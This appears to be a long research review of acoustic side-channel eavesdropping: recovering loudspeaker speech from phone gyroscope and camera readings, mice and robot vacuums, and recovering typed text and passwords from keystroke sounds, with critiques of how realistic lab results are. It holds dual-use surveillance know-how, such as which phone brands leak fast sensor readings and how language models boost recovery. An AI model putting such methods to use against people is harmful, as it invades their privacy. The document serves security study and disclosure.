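Of the 26 phones above the limit, 14 were sold under the vivo and iQOO brands, six under OPPO and OnePlus, five under Xiaomi and Redmi, and one under Honor. The four Samsung phones provided about 30 readings a second or none, and the two Google phones provided none. The six fastest phones all date from 2025 or 2026. iPhones do not pass these camera readings to apps, and they limit ordinary gyroscope readings to 100 a second.

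Four of the six fastest phones had privacy switches, but on all four the readings continued at full speed with either switch off. If a user turned off the camera, the app would get blank pictures but still receive a trace of whatever the loudspeaker was playing.

To eavesdrop this way, an app must have permission to use the camera, and the rear camera must be active while the loudspeaker plays someone's voice. This could happen if someone shows a document to the camera during a video call on speakerphone. The camera can point at anything, and the lens can even be covered. The eavesdropper could be the app's developer or the supplier of a component inside it, such as a program that adds filters to the picture.

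The eavesdropping app does not always need camera access itself. On five of the six phones, when one app opened the camera, another app that had been limited to 200 readings a second began to receive 400 to 500. At that rate, the software could still recover about a third of the words.

The test used 816 audiobook sentences, read by 16 people whose voices were not in the training data. Accuracy ranged from 45.0% to 61.8% across the six phones and dropped sharply when the volume was turned down. The table gives averages for the six phones, before any correction by a language model. "Content words" are the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs that carry most of the meaning.

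| Position and volume | Word accuracy | Content words recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| On a table, 100% volume | 52.1% | 39.9% |
| In the hand, 100% volume | 45.7% | 34.1% |
| On a table, 80% volume | 34.7% | 24.8% |
| On a table, 60% volume | 19.2% | 12.6% |

Holding the phone affected accuracy less than turning the volume down to 80%. At full volume, most errors were wrong words rather than missing ones. As the volume fell, the sensor's noise masked weak syllables and the software missed more words.

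The software recovered short function words such as "the" and "of" (68.1% of them at full volume) much more often than content words. A word accuracy of about 50% therefore overstates how many of the important words an eavesdropper would get. Correction by a large language model raised the share of content words recovered to 53.2%. It corrected 27% of the content words the software had got wrong, but introduced errors in about 7% of those it had got right.

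Transcripts can be much more or less readable than average. One sentence that scored 50% came out as "i ll be glad to sty sir she replied", where the speaker had said "try" and "he". Most readers could guess "try", but nothing in the sentence suggests "he". A sentence about "cursing people who had wronged him" scored 40% and lost its meaning, coming out as "he seemd be courly people wold wise him".

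Ji and colleagues told the affected manufacturers about the camera route but report receiving no reply. They recommend that Android either stop passing these readings to ordinary apps or apply the limit of 200 readings per second and the privacy switches to them as well.

### Why software trained on one phone fails on another

An eavesdropper can seldom borrow the victim's phone to collect training data, so it is more realistic to test on a model of phone that supplied none. Accuracy usually drops in these cross-device tests because each model of phone distorts speech in its own way.

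The main cause is resonance. A phone's case vibrates more readily at some frequencies than others, as a wine glass does. Near one of these natural frequencies, f₀, the case multiplies a vibration of frequency f by roughly

r × f₀² ÷ √((f₀² − f²)² + (2 × ζ × f₀ × f)²),

where r is how strongly the vibration reaches the sensor and ζ is the damping, or how quickly the case stops ringing. At f = f₀ this comes to r ÷ 2ζ. A case with a damping of 0.05 therefore multiplies the vibration by 10r, and one with a damping of 0.25 only by 2r. A real phone has several resonances at different frequencies, so the same vowel leaves a different pattern in each model. Differences in sampling rate add to the problem, because aliasing then moves the higher harmonics to different places.

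Ji and colleagues measured the effect by testing ISpyU on the six fastest phones. They rebuilt it from the published description because its developers had not released it. They made six versions, each tuned on about 24 hours of recordings from one phone. Word accuracy averaged 36.6% on the phone each version was tuned for and 25.9% on the other five. The version tuned on the vivo X300s scored 57.3% on that phone, 31.4% on the closely related X300 Pro, and 18% to 19% on the other four.

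Spreading the 24 hours of recordings across five phones and testing on the sixth raised the average only slightly, to 29.7%. Real recordings from a handful of phones cover too few of the possible distortions.

The researchers trained their own system, which scored 52.1%, without any recordings from real phones. They ran about 960 hours of audiobook readings through a simulated phone whose resonances, sampling rate and noise changed at random. Because of this variation, the recogniser had to learn patterns that survive the distortion. Without the varied resonances and sampling rates, it scored 8.2%. Varying only the sampling rate raised this to 30.6%, and varying only the resonances raised it to 41.5%.

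The new system beat the rebuilt ISpyU on all six phones, even when ISpyU had been tuned on the phone being tested. ISpyU's developers might have got better results from their own system, so the size of the lead is uncertain. But the drop from 36.6% to 25.9% compares ISpyU with itself, and it shows that a high score on a familiar phone is a poor guide to performance on a stranger's phone.

Ji and colleagues had used the same approach with the accelerometer in July 2026. Their attack reads the sensor in the ordinary way, so an app written for Android 12 or later must declare the special permission to get enough readings. The table compares the two studies.

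| | July: accelerometer | November: gyroscope readings from the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements a second | 404–502 | 799–998 |
| Mean word accuracy | 38.1% | 52.1% |
| After correction by a language model | 46.3% | 60.1% |
| ISpyU on the phone it was tuned for | 33.3% | 36.6% |
| ISpyU on other phones | 23.5% | 25.9% |

The faster readings probably account for much of November's higher score. When the researchers reduced the November data to 400–499 readings a second, accuracy was 32.4%, slightly below the July result. The two studies used different phones, though, so the comparison doesn't show that the accelerometer is the better sensor.

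The July results varied more between phones. After correction by a language model, accuracy ranged from 24.2% on Google's Pixel 9 to 67.7% on a 2021 Xiaomi phone. Two Samsung phones scored 57.2% and 59.9%, although the camera attack recovered little or nothing useful from Samsung phones. A phone that is safe from one of these attacks may therefore be vulnerable to the other. In the July tests, the phones lay on a desk in an anechoic chamber, a room built to absorb echoes. At half volume, average accuracy fell to 11.2%.

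The July paper reports that its system has a 97% advantage over ISpyU. That figure is based on the system's transcripts after a language model corrected them, but apparently on ISpyU's uncorrected transcripts. With both uncorrected, the advantage is still large, at about 62%.

The cross-device problem also affects much easier tasks. The July study included a rebuilt version of AccelEve, which recognises only single words. It got 72% to 85% of digits right on the phone that supplied its training data, but an average of 43% on other phones. The simulation-trained system got 75% without training on data from any of those phones.

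### Computer mice

An optical mouse tracks its movement by repeatedly photographing the surface beneath it and comparing the pictures. *Invisible Ears at Your Fingertips* describes how speech makes that surface vibrate very slightly and how a high-performance mouse can register the vibration as movement.

The raw signal is poor, so the Mic-E-Mouse system first filters out noise and corrects for uneven timing between measurements. A neural network then cleans up the signal further. In controlled conditions, these steps improved the ratio of speech power to noise power by up to 19 decibels, or about 80 times.

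Mic-E-Mouse achieved roughly 42% to 61% speech recognition accuracy on two collections of recordings: AudioMNIST, which contains only spoken digits, and VCTK, which contains whole sentences read aloud. The same accuracy would be a much stronger result on sentences than on digits. Because the tests used recordings, the scores do not measure how well a mouse would pick up someone talking at a desk.

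The researchers varied the loudness and language of the speech, the background noise and the material under the mouse. They also varied the sensor's resolution and the rate at which the mouse reported its position, both of which tend to be higher in gaming mice.

### Robot vacuum cleaners

LidarPhone, the robot-vacuum attack mentioned earlier, measures the brightness of the robot's reflected laser light. The brightness changes very slightly when sound shakes an object the laser hits, such as a waste bin.

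*Spying with Your Robot Vacuum Cleaner* (Sami, Dai and colleagues, 2020) tested this with more than 30,000 clips of spoken digits and music, totaling over 19 hours. A computer speaker played the digits and a television soundbar played the music. The system classified about 91% of the digits and 90% of the music correctly.

Both were closed-vocabulary tests. In *Robot vacuum cleaners can be used by hackers to 'spy'*, the National University of Singapore, where several of the researchers worked, presented the results as a way to listen to private conversations. The researchers, Sami, Tan and colleagues (2020), describe a narrower scenario in a shorter paper, *LidarPhone*, in which an eavesdropper wants the digits of a credit card or social security number that someone reads out during an online call. As with the phone attacks, the voice at risk is the one coming out of the loudspeaker.

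The security company Bitdefender points out that the eavesdropper would first have to break into the robot's software. The object must also vibrate enough. According to Vumetric's *New 'LidarPhone' Attack Uses Robot Vacuum Cleaners for Eavesdropping* (2020), the researchers said that the vibration is weaker if the object does not touch the loudspeaker, and that the robot moves while it cleans but would be a better listening device when standing still.

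## Can software tell what someone types from the sound?

Software can work out much of what someone types from the sound of the keys, but the highest scores come from tests under favourable conditions. In 2023 a program identified 95% of single key presses on the laptop it had trained on. On unfamiliar laptops, similar programs identified only about half, and a system designed for unfamiliar laptops identified 81%. A method in a July 2026 study needed no training on the victim's keyboard and recovered 99% of the characters in a short passage of plain English, but it did much worse on random passwords.

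An ordinary microphone picks up typing directly, so faint vibrations and missing frequencies are less of a problem than in recovering speech. The difficulty is telling apart dozens of keys that make almost the same click.

### Why keys sound different

Pressing a key makes a short burst of sound across many frequencies. Maurya, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *DECKER*, trace the sound to the switch under the key, the keycap, escaping air, the ringing of the laptop's case and echoes from nearby surfaces. Neighbouring keys sound alike because their vibrations take similar paths through the case. Keys that are far apart, such as q and p, differ more in their mix of frequencies and in how quickly their sound fades.

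The paper describes the recording as

recorded sound = h ∗ s,

where s is the sound of the key itself and h the effect of the particular keyboard. The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, which here means that the keyboard strengthens some frequencies, weakens others and adds its own ringing. A microphone records only the combination, so a program that hears just one laptop has no way of learning which part belongs to the key.

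To identify a key press, software first finds it, usually by looking for a sudden rise in sound energy, and cuts out a fraction of a second around it. Harrison, Toreini and Mehrnezhad (2023), in *A Practical Deep Learning-Based Acoustic Side Channel Attack on Keyboards*, turned each clip into a picture with time on one axis, frequency on the other, and brightness showing loudness. A MacBook key leaves two marks in the picture, one as it goes down and one as it comes back up. A neural network designed to recognise photographs then gave every key a probability and chose the most likely one.

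### From office keyboards to internet calls

The usual starting point for this research is a 2004 study by Dmitri Asonov and Rakesh Agrawal. They used a neural network to identify keys by sound on the tall plastic keyboards of the time, and also succeeded with a cash-machine keypad, a corded telephone and two keys of a laptop. According to Harrison and colleagues, two later teams could not reproduce the neural network's results.

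In 2005 Li Zhuang, Feng Zhou and Doug Tygar showed that an eavesdropper does not need labelled recordings. Their software grouped similar clicks, used the statistics of English to estimate which letter each group stood for, and then corrected the spelling and grammar. If the first attempt reads "Hwllo", the w should almost certainly be an e. Other researchers compared the sounds with words in a dictionary.

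Later studies tried to identify keystrokes from the sound heard at the other end of a call. In a 2017 study of six laptops on Skype, the correct key was among the software's five best guesses 91.7% of the time, provided the eavesdropper knew the victim's typing style. This is a lenient test, because five guesses per key leave nearly ten million possible spellings for a ten-letter word. A 2018 study of voice calls reported 74.3% accuracy per keystroke.

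### The 2023 laptop study

Harrison and colleagues tested the 36 letter and digit keys of one 16-inch MacBook Pro. They pressed each key 25 times in a row, varying the finger and the force, for a total of 900 presses. For one set of recordings, they placed a phone 17 centimetres from the laptop, on a folded cloth that reduced vibration from the desk. For the other, they used the video-call program Zoom to record the typing through the laptop's own microphones.

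The network identified 95% of the test presses from the phone recordings and 93% from the Zoom recordings. Each test used 180 presses, an average of five per key. The network therefore made nine mistakes on the phone recordings and about four more on Zoom, too small a difference to rank the two. In five of the nine phone mistakes, it chose a key next to the correct one.

The Zoom test did not show what someone else on the call would have heard, because the meeting had only one participant and the laptop saved the recording itself. Even at its lowest setting, Zoom's noise suppression made the volume of the clicks vary so much that the researchers had their software adjust its threshold until it found the correct number of presses, which an eavesdropper would not know.

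The Zoom result also depended on how the researchers divided the data. In preliminary trials, the network reached 96% accuracy when they split the key presses at random. With the same training settings, it reached only 44% when each part of the split had the same number of presses of every key. The researchers suspect that Zoom's noise reduction had damaged the recordings of some keys more than others. Even so, a difference this large raises doubts about whether the method would reliably reach 93% on new recordings.

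The experiment left out most of what makes typing difficult to follow. It used only one laptop, did not compare typists and did not test natural text, in which people type at varying speeds and one click can overlap the next. Recording each key in a single run may also have helped the network, because any background sound particular to that run would have helped identify the key. Harrison and colleagues argue that the attack could affect many people because laptops of the same model have the same keyboard, but showing this would require training on one MacBook and testing on another. They also cite an earlier study in which recognition fell from 64% to 40% when people touch-typed.

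### From one key to a whole password

Even a small error rate per key adds up over a password. If the software finds every press, and a mistake on one key makes a mistake on the next no more or less likely, the chance of getting all n characters right is

pⁿ,

where p is the accuracy per key. For a 12-character password, 95% accuracy gives 0.95¹², or about 54%. An accuracy of 93% gives about 42%.

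Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since a noisy room or a hurried typist affects many presses at once. This can help the eavesdropper. If half of all recordings gave 100% accuracy and the other half 90%, the average would still be 95%, but the software would get the whole password right 64% of the time. Missing a press does more damage than misidentifying one, because the guess is then a character short and every later character is in the wrong place.

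Capital letters are a further problem. None of the studies Harrison and colleagues reviewed could pick out the sound of someone releasing the shift key while other keys were clicking. An eavesdropper who heard shift go down would not know how many of the following characters it applied to.

Errors in ordinary prose are much easier to correct than errors in random passwords. If software produces "bring the bkue foldet", the mistakes are obvious, and the right letters are next to the wrong ones on the keyboard. In a random password, "x7kq" is as plausible as "x7lq". When Maurya and colleagues added a language model to their system, the share of passwords it recovered rose by 8 to 12 percentage points for passwords like those people choose, with familiar patterns and substitutions. For random strings, it rose by at most 2 to 3 points.

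### Keyboards the software has not heard

Maurya and colleagues recorded 53 people typing on 37 laptop keyboards, in places from quiet libraries to cafés. They recorded the sound through separate microphones, the laptops' own microphones and internet calls. The table shows how often several systems identified the right key on keyboards that were included in their training and on keyboards that were not.

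| System | Familiar keyboards | Unfamiliar keyboards |
|---|---|---|
| CoAtNet, the type of network used in the 2023 study | 90.7% | 49.6% |
| ECAPA-TDNN, a network developed for recognising voices | 95.3% | 58.1% |
| Best combination of the two | 97.3% | 66.2% |
| DECKER | 98.9% | 81.3% |
| DECKER without its keyboard filter | 96.9% | 63.7% |

Software that identifies each key with 81.3% accuracy would get a complete 12-character password right about 8% of the time, while at 49.6% accuracy it would succeed about once in 4,500 attempts.

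The drop resembles the one in cross-device tests of phone motion sensors, and has a similar cause. In *Domain-Invariant and Language-Model-Assisted Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards*, a thesis that builds on the same work, Maurya (2026) argues that ordinary networks rely on the way one particular keyboard's case rings instead of on the sounds of the keys, so they make mistakes when the case changes.

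DECKER is designed to remove the keyboard's effect on the sound. A filter first removes some of the laptop's effect. During training, another network learns to identify which laptop produced each click, while the main network learns to make that identification fail. The main network also learns to treat the same key on different laptops as similar, and trains on artificially altered clicks that simulate laptops missing from its training data. A simple program could identify the laptop from the processed sound 94.2% of the time without the filter, but only 21.7% with it.

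The 81.3% figure relies on accurate timing from a web page that logged the moment of every press. When the researchers shifted those times at random by up to 20 milliseconds, accuracy fell to 75.4%. Adding five false presses for every hundred real ones lowered it to 71.2%.

Language models then corrected the text. The strongest, GPT-4, raised the share of correct characters from 81.3% to 93.2%, and the share of sentences that matched from 42.6% to 72.8%. The 42.6% is surprisingly high. If errors were independent, software with 81.3% accuracy would get a 40-character sentence entirely right about once in 4,000 attempts. Either the errors were concentrated in a minority of sentences, or "match" meant something looser than a perfect copy.

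The choice of text may also have inflated the language models' results. Participants typed a standard paragraph that opens with a version of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", which appears many times in any language model's training data, so a stranger's email would be harder to correct.

Background noise makes keystrokes harder to identify, even on a familiar keyboard. Ayati, Park and colleagues report in *Making Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Noisy Keyboards Viable* that leading networks, including the type used in 2023, are not very robust in realistic noise. They propose using large language models to correct the resulting "typos".

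*Acoustic Side Channel Attack on Keyboards Based on Typing Patterns* (2024) criticises many earlier studies for overlooking typing style. Its method relies on typing rhythm and an English dictionary. Tom's Hardware's *Typing sounds can be used to determine keystrokes* reports an overall success rate of 43% in tests with more than 20 people and various background sounds. This is less than half the 2023 figure, but the conditions were closer to ordinary typing, and the two rates may not measure the same thing.

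### The 99% result of July 2026

The 99% figure reported in July 2026 comes from *Transforming Keystroke Noise to Text* (Okada, Ito and colleagues, 2026). The system avoids the problem of unfamiliar keyboards by learning from the victim's own typing, with no labels showing which keys were pressed.

The software works like someone solving a coded message in which each letter has been replaced by a symbol. It groups clicks that sound alike and treats each group as a symbol. A small language model uses the surrounding text to estimate which character each symbol stands for, allowing for groups that mix several keys. A large language model then corrects the result. Where the correction stays close to the small model's estimate, the software treats the letters as known, uses them to relabel similar clicks, and repeats the process.

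This repetition accounts for much of the accuracy. In the main test, the system had 47% of the characters right before it repeated the process and 99% afterwards. An older statistical method needed about 1,200 keystrokes to reach 97%, a dictionary method needed 350, and the new system needed 100.

Those 100 keystrokes came to just 17 words, so 99% means one wrong character in the opening of a single passage. The passage began "computers have become an essential part of everyday life", which is about as predictable as English gets. The conditions were favourable in other ways too:

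- A phone recorded the typing from beside the laptop, a 2019 MacBook Pro.
- The researchers typed all the text themselves.
- The system knew only 29 characters: the lowercase letters, the space, the comma and the full stop, with no digits or capitals.
- The researchers could check where the software had detected key presses, and add, remove or move them by hand.

The last condition matters because Okada and colleagues say their method depends on separating the key presses reliably and on typing slow enough that the clicks seldom overlap.

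Kaspersky's *Acoustic keylogging* (2026) describes a system that learns from a sample of keystrokes and then reads later typing with 99% accuracy. In the paper, however, the 99% is the accuracy on the same keystrokes the system learned from. CyberInsider's *New AI attack can reconstruct typed text from keyboard sounds* is closer to the paper and mentions the phone beside the MacBook.

Okada and colleagues also tested four laptops from Apple, Dell, HP and Lenovo, using three short business emails. With the phone beside the laptop, accuracy was high on all four after about 150 keystrokes. They then replaced the phone with a contact microphone, which picks up vibration from a solid surface. When it was fixed to the same desk 3 metres away, accuracy was high after 150 keystrokes on three laptops and after 200 to 250 on the Dell. It also worked through a wall when the victim's desk was close to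 the other side, though the Dell and the Lenovo needed 200 to 250 keystrokes.

### Typing heard over calls

In the July study, unlike the 2023 one, the eavesdropper recorded the sound of typing after it had travelled through a call. The table gives approximate accuracy after 200 keystrokes, averaged over the three emails.

| Laptop | Google Meet | Microsoft Teams | Zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacBook | about 90% | over 95% | nearly 100% |
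| HP | about 90% | high 80s | low 80s |
| Dell | over 90% | under 50% | over 95% |
| Lenovo | 60% | under 50% | under 60% |

With more typing, every combination eventually passed 90%. Most needed no more than 250 keystrokes, or about three lines of an email.

All of these calls had noise suppression switched off, because it can remove much of the sound of typing. Okada and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that some users don't have strong suppression or turn it off. Google, for example, offers its cloud-based version only to certain paying customers. The scores apply to users without strong suppression, and do not show how much typing could be recovered from a call with it on.

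The researchers told the laptop makers and call providers about their findings before publishing, and three replied. One was reviewing the report, another said the behaviour did not meet its criteria for a vulnerability that needed fixing, and the third called it a known type of attack.

### What the July study found about passwords

The Russian security site SecurityLab reported the result under the headline *Точность 99%. Новая акустическая атака идеально распознаёт введённые пароли по стуку клавиш* (Antipov, 2026), which states that the attack recognises typed passwords "perfectly". The article itself describes text recovery in controlled conditions, and the paper contradicts the headline.

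Okada and colleagues tested 100 random passwords of lowercase letters, with the contact microphone 3 metres away on the same desk. The victim first typed an ordinary email. The system learned the sound of each key from it, then ranked its guesses for each password. The table shows how often the correct password ranked first, or in the top 100, when the system had learned from the full 426-character email.

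| Password length | First guess | First 100 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 letters | 40% | 90% |
| 7 letters | 34% | 80% |
| 10 letters | 22% | 60% |

The first-guess scores would correspond to an accuracy of about 83% to 86% per letter if errors were independent. That range is a better guide to what the system can tell from sound alone than the 99% figure, although the microphone was also further away than in the headline test.

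The leak is still serious, because 100 guesses were enough to find a ten-letter password in 60% of cases, out of about 141 trillion possibilities. But the system first needed plenty of ordinary typing to learn from. With only 150 keystrokes, its first guess was right for about 10% of five-letter passwords, and 1,000 guesses found fewer than 20% of ten-letter ones.

Real passwords often include capitals, digits and symbols, which the test left out. An eavesdropper would also have to work out which part of the recording was the password. Okada and colleagues suggest that an irregular rhythm, or text that makes no sense as English, might reveal it, but they did not test this.

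## How much of the laboratory performance would survive in real use?

Much of the laboratory performance could carry over to real use when the voice comes from a phone's own loudspeaker. But methods that rely on vibration have recovered very few words from someone talking in a room when the vocabulary is unrestricted. Researchers already test lip reading and typing attacks on real people, but the scores also drop outside favourable conditions.

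Much of the direct evidence on live speech comes from Nitesh Saxena's research group, which ran an experiment in 2018 and published a review in 2021. The group also builds attacks of this kind, including Spearphone, so its criticism comes from within the field.

### Live voices and shared tables

In *Speechless*, Anand and Saxena (2018) repeated the Gyrophone set-up, in which a phone lies on the same table as a loudspeaker, then varied the sound source and what connected it to the phone. They used one phone model, which took 200 motion readings a second, and tried three wooden desks and a plastic tabletop.

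A loudspeaker with a subwoofer played spoken digits at 99 decibels on the same table as a phone. The phone's vertical accelerometer readings varied 5 to 64 times as widely as in a silent room. When the researchers put the phone on a separate surface and kept the volume the same, the readings looked like those from silence. Only the physical contact had changed, so loudness alone cannot explain the effect, and the loudspeaker must have been shaking the table. With low test tones, the signal was about as strong four feet along the table as at one foot.

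Weaker loudspeakers had much less effect. Speech from a laptop on the same table left no visible trace, though the accelerometer responded faintly to low tones. Speech from another phone on a separate surface also left no visible trace.

Ten people then spoke digits 10 centimetres from the phone without touching the table, first in a normal voice and then shouting as loudly as they could. Anand and Saxena found no visible sign of speech in either case.

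The 2018 test found no visible sign of live speech, but it does not rule out a faint trace. The researchers inspected plots of the readings and measured how widely the readings swung in each half-second, without training software to recognise words. Their method also found no speech in the gyroscope readings when the loudspeaker shared the phone's table, although Michalevsky and colleagues had recognised 65% of digits from one familiar speaker in that same arrangement. A trained model can therefore use traces that this kind of inspection misses.

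### The 2021 review

Walker and Saxena (2021) looked at ten earlier studies in *SoK: Assessing the Threat Potential of Vibration-based Attacks against Live Speech*. They did not repeat the experiments. They took seven conditions from each paper and marked each one as realistic or as favourable to the attack. In their realistic case:

- a live person talks at 40 to 60 decibels;
- the sound travels only through the air;
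- the talker is more than 2 metres from the vibrating object;
- the background noise is above 60 decibels;
- the sensor is a cheap one with a low sampling rate;
- the researchers try to recognise unrestricted speech.

(The first item covers two conditions, the source and its volume.) The score for each study is

score = number of favourable conditions ÷ 7.

A score below 0.33 means the attack is "highly likely" to work on live speech outside the laboratory, and a score above 0.66 means it is "not likely" to. The review put five studies in the "not likely" group, five in the middle group and none in the "highly likely" group.

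The review's table lists only two of the ten as using live talkers. In PitchIn, someone spoke at 85 decibels, a metre from a group of motion and vibration sensors, and listeners recognised some of the words in the reconstructed sound. In V-Speech, the sensors were in the nose pads of the talker's own glasses. The review lists the visual microphone as a loudspeaker study, which leaves out that study's two unscored recordings of live speech. Saxena's group is inconsistent about AccelWord, a system that detects command words with a phone's accelerometer. In its 2018 paper, the group reports, after checking with AccelWord's first author, that AccelWord's tests used no live speech. The review describes an AccelWord test with ten live speakers but lists the source as a loudspeaker.

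The scores are poor predictions. The formula leaves out how well an attack worked, so an experiment that recovered no words under realistic conditions would count as "highly likely" to succeed. All seven conditions have equal weight, although Walker and Saxena suspect that loudness matters more than most. Volumes between 60 and 70 decibels, common for ordinary speech measured a metre away, are neither "normal" nor "loud". The review also seems to miscalculate LidarPhone's score. It describes three of the conditions as realistic, which leaves four favourable ones and gives a score of 0.57, in the middle group, but it reports 0.71, which is "not likely". With that correction, the split is six to four.

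The list of conditions is more useful than the scores, partly because it shows what papers leave out. Two of three earlier laser studies the review examined did not report how loud the speech was, how it reached the object or how noisy the room was. Without those details, a good result is weak evidence that the method would work on a conversation in an office.

### Does later work change the picture?

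Anand and Saxena concluded in 2018 that the threat was limited to fairly powerful loudspeakers on a shared surface. Later work overturned part of that conclusion. AccelEve, Spearphone and their successors succeeded with a phone's own small loudspeaker, because it shares a case with the sensors.

The review's statement that intelligible speech needs at least 5,000 readings a second also looks too strict now that software can recognise the words. *I Spy You*, the paper that introduced ISpyU, reports 53.3% to 59.9% word accuracy from sensors taking 500 readings a second. The system's dictionary held 2,000 to 10,000 words, far more than ten digits but well short of an open vocabulary. Ji and colleagues recovered about half the words at up to 1,000 readings a second.

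The finding about live talkers has held up better. Motion sensors can pick up live speech when the talker is wearing them. Cao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *I Can Hear You Without a Microphone*, tested earphones on 14 people and report promising recognition of the wearer's own words. (They named their system EarSpy, like the unrelated attack on phone earpieces by Mahdad and colleagues.) Shi, Xu and colleagues (2021) did something similar with virtual-reality headsets, whose sensors register facial movements and vibrations in the bones of the head. In both cases the voice reaches the sensor through solid material, as a loudspeaker's sound does through a table. Neither study shows that a phone's motion sensors can pick up the speech of someone sitting next to it. The 2018 live test still needs to be repeated with faster sensors and a trained recogniser.

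Other kinds of sensor give mixed evidence. In the later laser test by Walker and Saxena, listeners recovered less than 1% of the words of a live talker half a metre from a cup. Radar has done better, but mainly in tests that used single digits and tinfoil. In the live test in *Who Speaks What from Afar*, the recovered signal improved when two men joined a woman at the table. The researchers credit the men's lower voices, which shake objects more strongly. Three people are too few to establish this, but if they are right, tests on mostly male voices would overstate how well radar works on women. *Wavesdropper* describes aiming radar through a wall at the talker's throat, which moves far more directly with the voice than a nearby object does. The May 2026 result with optical fibre may be the strongest evidence that live speech can be recovered at a distance, but it has no published error rate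 to compare.

Loudspeaker tests still matter because people hold confidential meetings over speakerphones, and *We Can Hear You with mmWave Radar!* treats loudspeaker playback as a target in its own right.

### The conditions that decide practicality

*A survey of acoustic eavesdropping attacks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) groups methods by whether they use motion sensors, optical sensors or radio. It compares systems on points such as whether they are non-intrusive, whether they can recover any word and whether they use machine learning. These points describe what a system can do, while most of the conditions in the 2021 review describe how hard its test was. A practical attack needs both the right capabilities and good results in hard tests.

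The table combines the two kinds of condition and adds lip reading and typing, which fall outside the survey's three groups. Set-up time has the least evidence, so the last column describes the work involved. The rows are not ranked because the tests differ so much.

| Method | Source tested | Distance | Clear view needed? | Noise | Earlier recordings needed | Vocabulary | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
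| Laser on an object | Loudspeaker; live speech almost unrecoverable | 3 m from laser to object | Yes | Quiet room only | None | Open | Finding and aiming at a suitable object |
| Video of an object, or light from a lamp | Loudspeaker; two unscored live recordings | Mostly up to 2 m for video, 35 m for a lamp | Yes | Draughts and footsteps could swamp video | None | A few set sentences | Finding a light object or a lit bulb; hours of processing for video |
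| Optical fibre | Loudspeaker; nearby speech in one unscored test | Voice within 2 m of adapted fibre | No | Noise near the fibre lowers accuracy | None in one test | Open | Access to the fibre, and in one study to the room |
| Lip reading | Live people on video | Effect not measured | Yes, and not in profile | Sound is irrelevant | None of the victim | Open | Getting usable video of the face |
| Radar | Mostly loudspeaker; a few live talkers | Up to 5 m in digit tests | No, for glass and thin partitions | Little evidence | Often the victim's voice | Mostly digits; some sentences | Placing the radar; a responsive object in the room |
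| Radio signal sent into headphones | Audio playing in the headphones | Good at 0.5 m, poor at 5 m with the usual receiver | No | Room noise should matter little | A test on the same product | Open | Identifying the device and getting close |
| Phone motion sensors and camera | Loudspeaker | Same phone, or nearby on the same surface | No | Some tests in loud rooms | Same phone model for older systems; none for the newest | Digits to open | Getting software onto the phone |
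| Computer mouse or robot vacuum | Loudspeaker | 1.5 m from loudspeaker to object, for the vacuum | Only for the vacuum's laser | Some tests in noise | Not settled | Digits; sentences for the mouse | Getting software onto the device |
| Sound of typing | Real typing | 3 m along a desk, or any distance over a call | No | Noise and call filters hide clicks | Victim's typing, or similar keyboards | Plain English far easier than passwords | Placing a microphone or joining a call |

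The eavesdropper can sometimes be far away even when the table gives a short distance. Someone who gets an app onto a phone can read its sensors from another country, although the loudspeaker has to be in the same phone or very near it.

Systems that need earlier recordings also differ greatly in how hard those recordings are to get. VibSpeech, the radar system from Wang and colleagues, needs only a few seconds of the victim's voice, which anyone could take from a politician's speeches but might struggle to get from a private person. Other systems need recordings from the same model of phone, which do not depend on knowing the victim.

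Most experiments make only one condition harder at a time, whereas a real room combines several difficulties. Shi and colleagues, for example, tested their radar separately on distance, walls and live talkers. The combined loss could be much greater than any single test suggests, because distance, a wall and a live talker's quieter voice all weaken the same faint signal.

Tests on familiar data can also overstate accuracy in real use. Lip-reading errors roughly doubled on the less familiar videos of WildVSR, and the rebuilt ISpyU lost more than a quarter of its word accuracy on phones it had not been tuned for.

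### Whether a transcript can be trusted

As the signal weakens, a recogniser with a language model relies more on which wording is likely. With no usable signal, it could still produce a sensible English sentence. The lip reader came close to this when it turned the single word "gondola" into "you are not alone".

These attacks increasingly rely on language models. *EchoLLM* describes a radar attack on bone-conduction headphones, which play sound through the skull. The attack uses context and aims to recover the meaning of the audio. That is sensible for an eavesdropper who wants the gist, but a sentence can have the right general meaning and the wrong name or date, and a score for meaning might barely drop because of the mistake.

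Even good recordings produce believable errors. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, in *Automatic transcription in policing contexts*, ran a modern recogniser on interviews with 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester. Each file contained one voice and lasted at most five minutes. The overall error rate was 10.3%, and about 60% of the errors were wrong words rather than missing or added ones. Of those wrong words, 32.4% changed the meaning but still made sense in context. Multiplying the three figures gives

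0.103 × 0.60 × 0.324 ≈ 0.02,

or about one word in 50. At 150 words a minute, that is three believable but misleading words every minute. Nearly two-thirds of them also sounded like the word that the man had actually said, and the researchers expect these to be the hardest for a human checker to spot.

These figures come from a small group of speakers and one recogniser, and they count single wrong words rather than invented sentences. They probably understate the problem for eavesdropping, where the signal is far worse. A police transcriber can also replay the recording to check a doubtful word, but an eavesdropper may have only a vibration trace that nobody can understand, or audio in which a network has already filled in the missing frequencies, so that replaying it would only repeat the network's guess.

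An eavesdropper could use confidence scores like those of the KAIST lip reader to discard the worst clips. But a low average score for a clip does not show which word is wrong, and a recogniser can give a high score to a common surname that nobody said.

### Who said it

Attributing words to the right person is difficult even with a microphone in the middle of the conversation. In *AI vs. human transcription* (2026), Eric Piza and Savannah Reid of Northeastern University studied 176 police body-camera videos, covering 73 incidents and about 23 hours. The AI transcripts shared much of their wording with human-edited versions but identified speakers noticeably less accurately, especially when several people were involved. The software had trouble when the speaker changed, according to Northeastern Global News' *AI turns bodycam footage into text. Can it keep the speakers straight?* (2026).

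The same article describes a report from Heber City, Utah, in January 2026. The film "The Princess and the Frog" was playing at the scene of a police encounter, and the software treated its dialogue as part of the encounter. The draft report stated that the officer had turned into a frog. That mistake was easy to catch, but a line about money or a weapon from a television drama would be much harder to separate from the conversation. Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports*, warn that AI can introduce errors into police reports even when officers review them.

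The radar in *Who Speaks What from Afar* told three live speakers apart almost every time, but the speakers stayed seated and said single digits. The body-camera software, by contrast, had to follow people in real encounters.

### What an eavesdropper can learn from fragments

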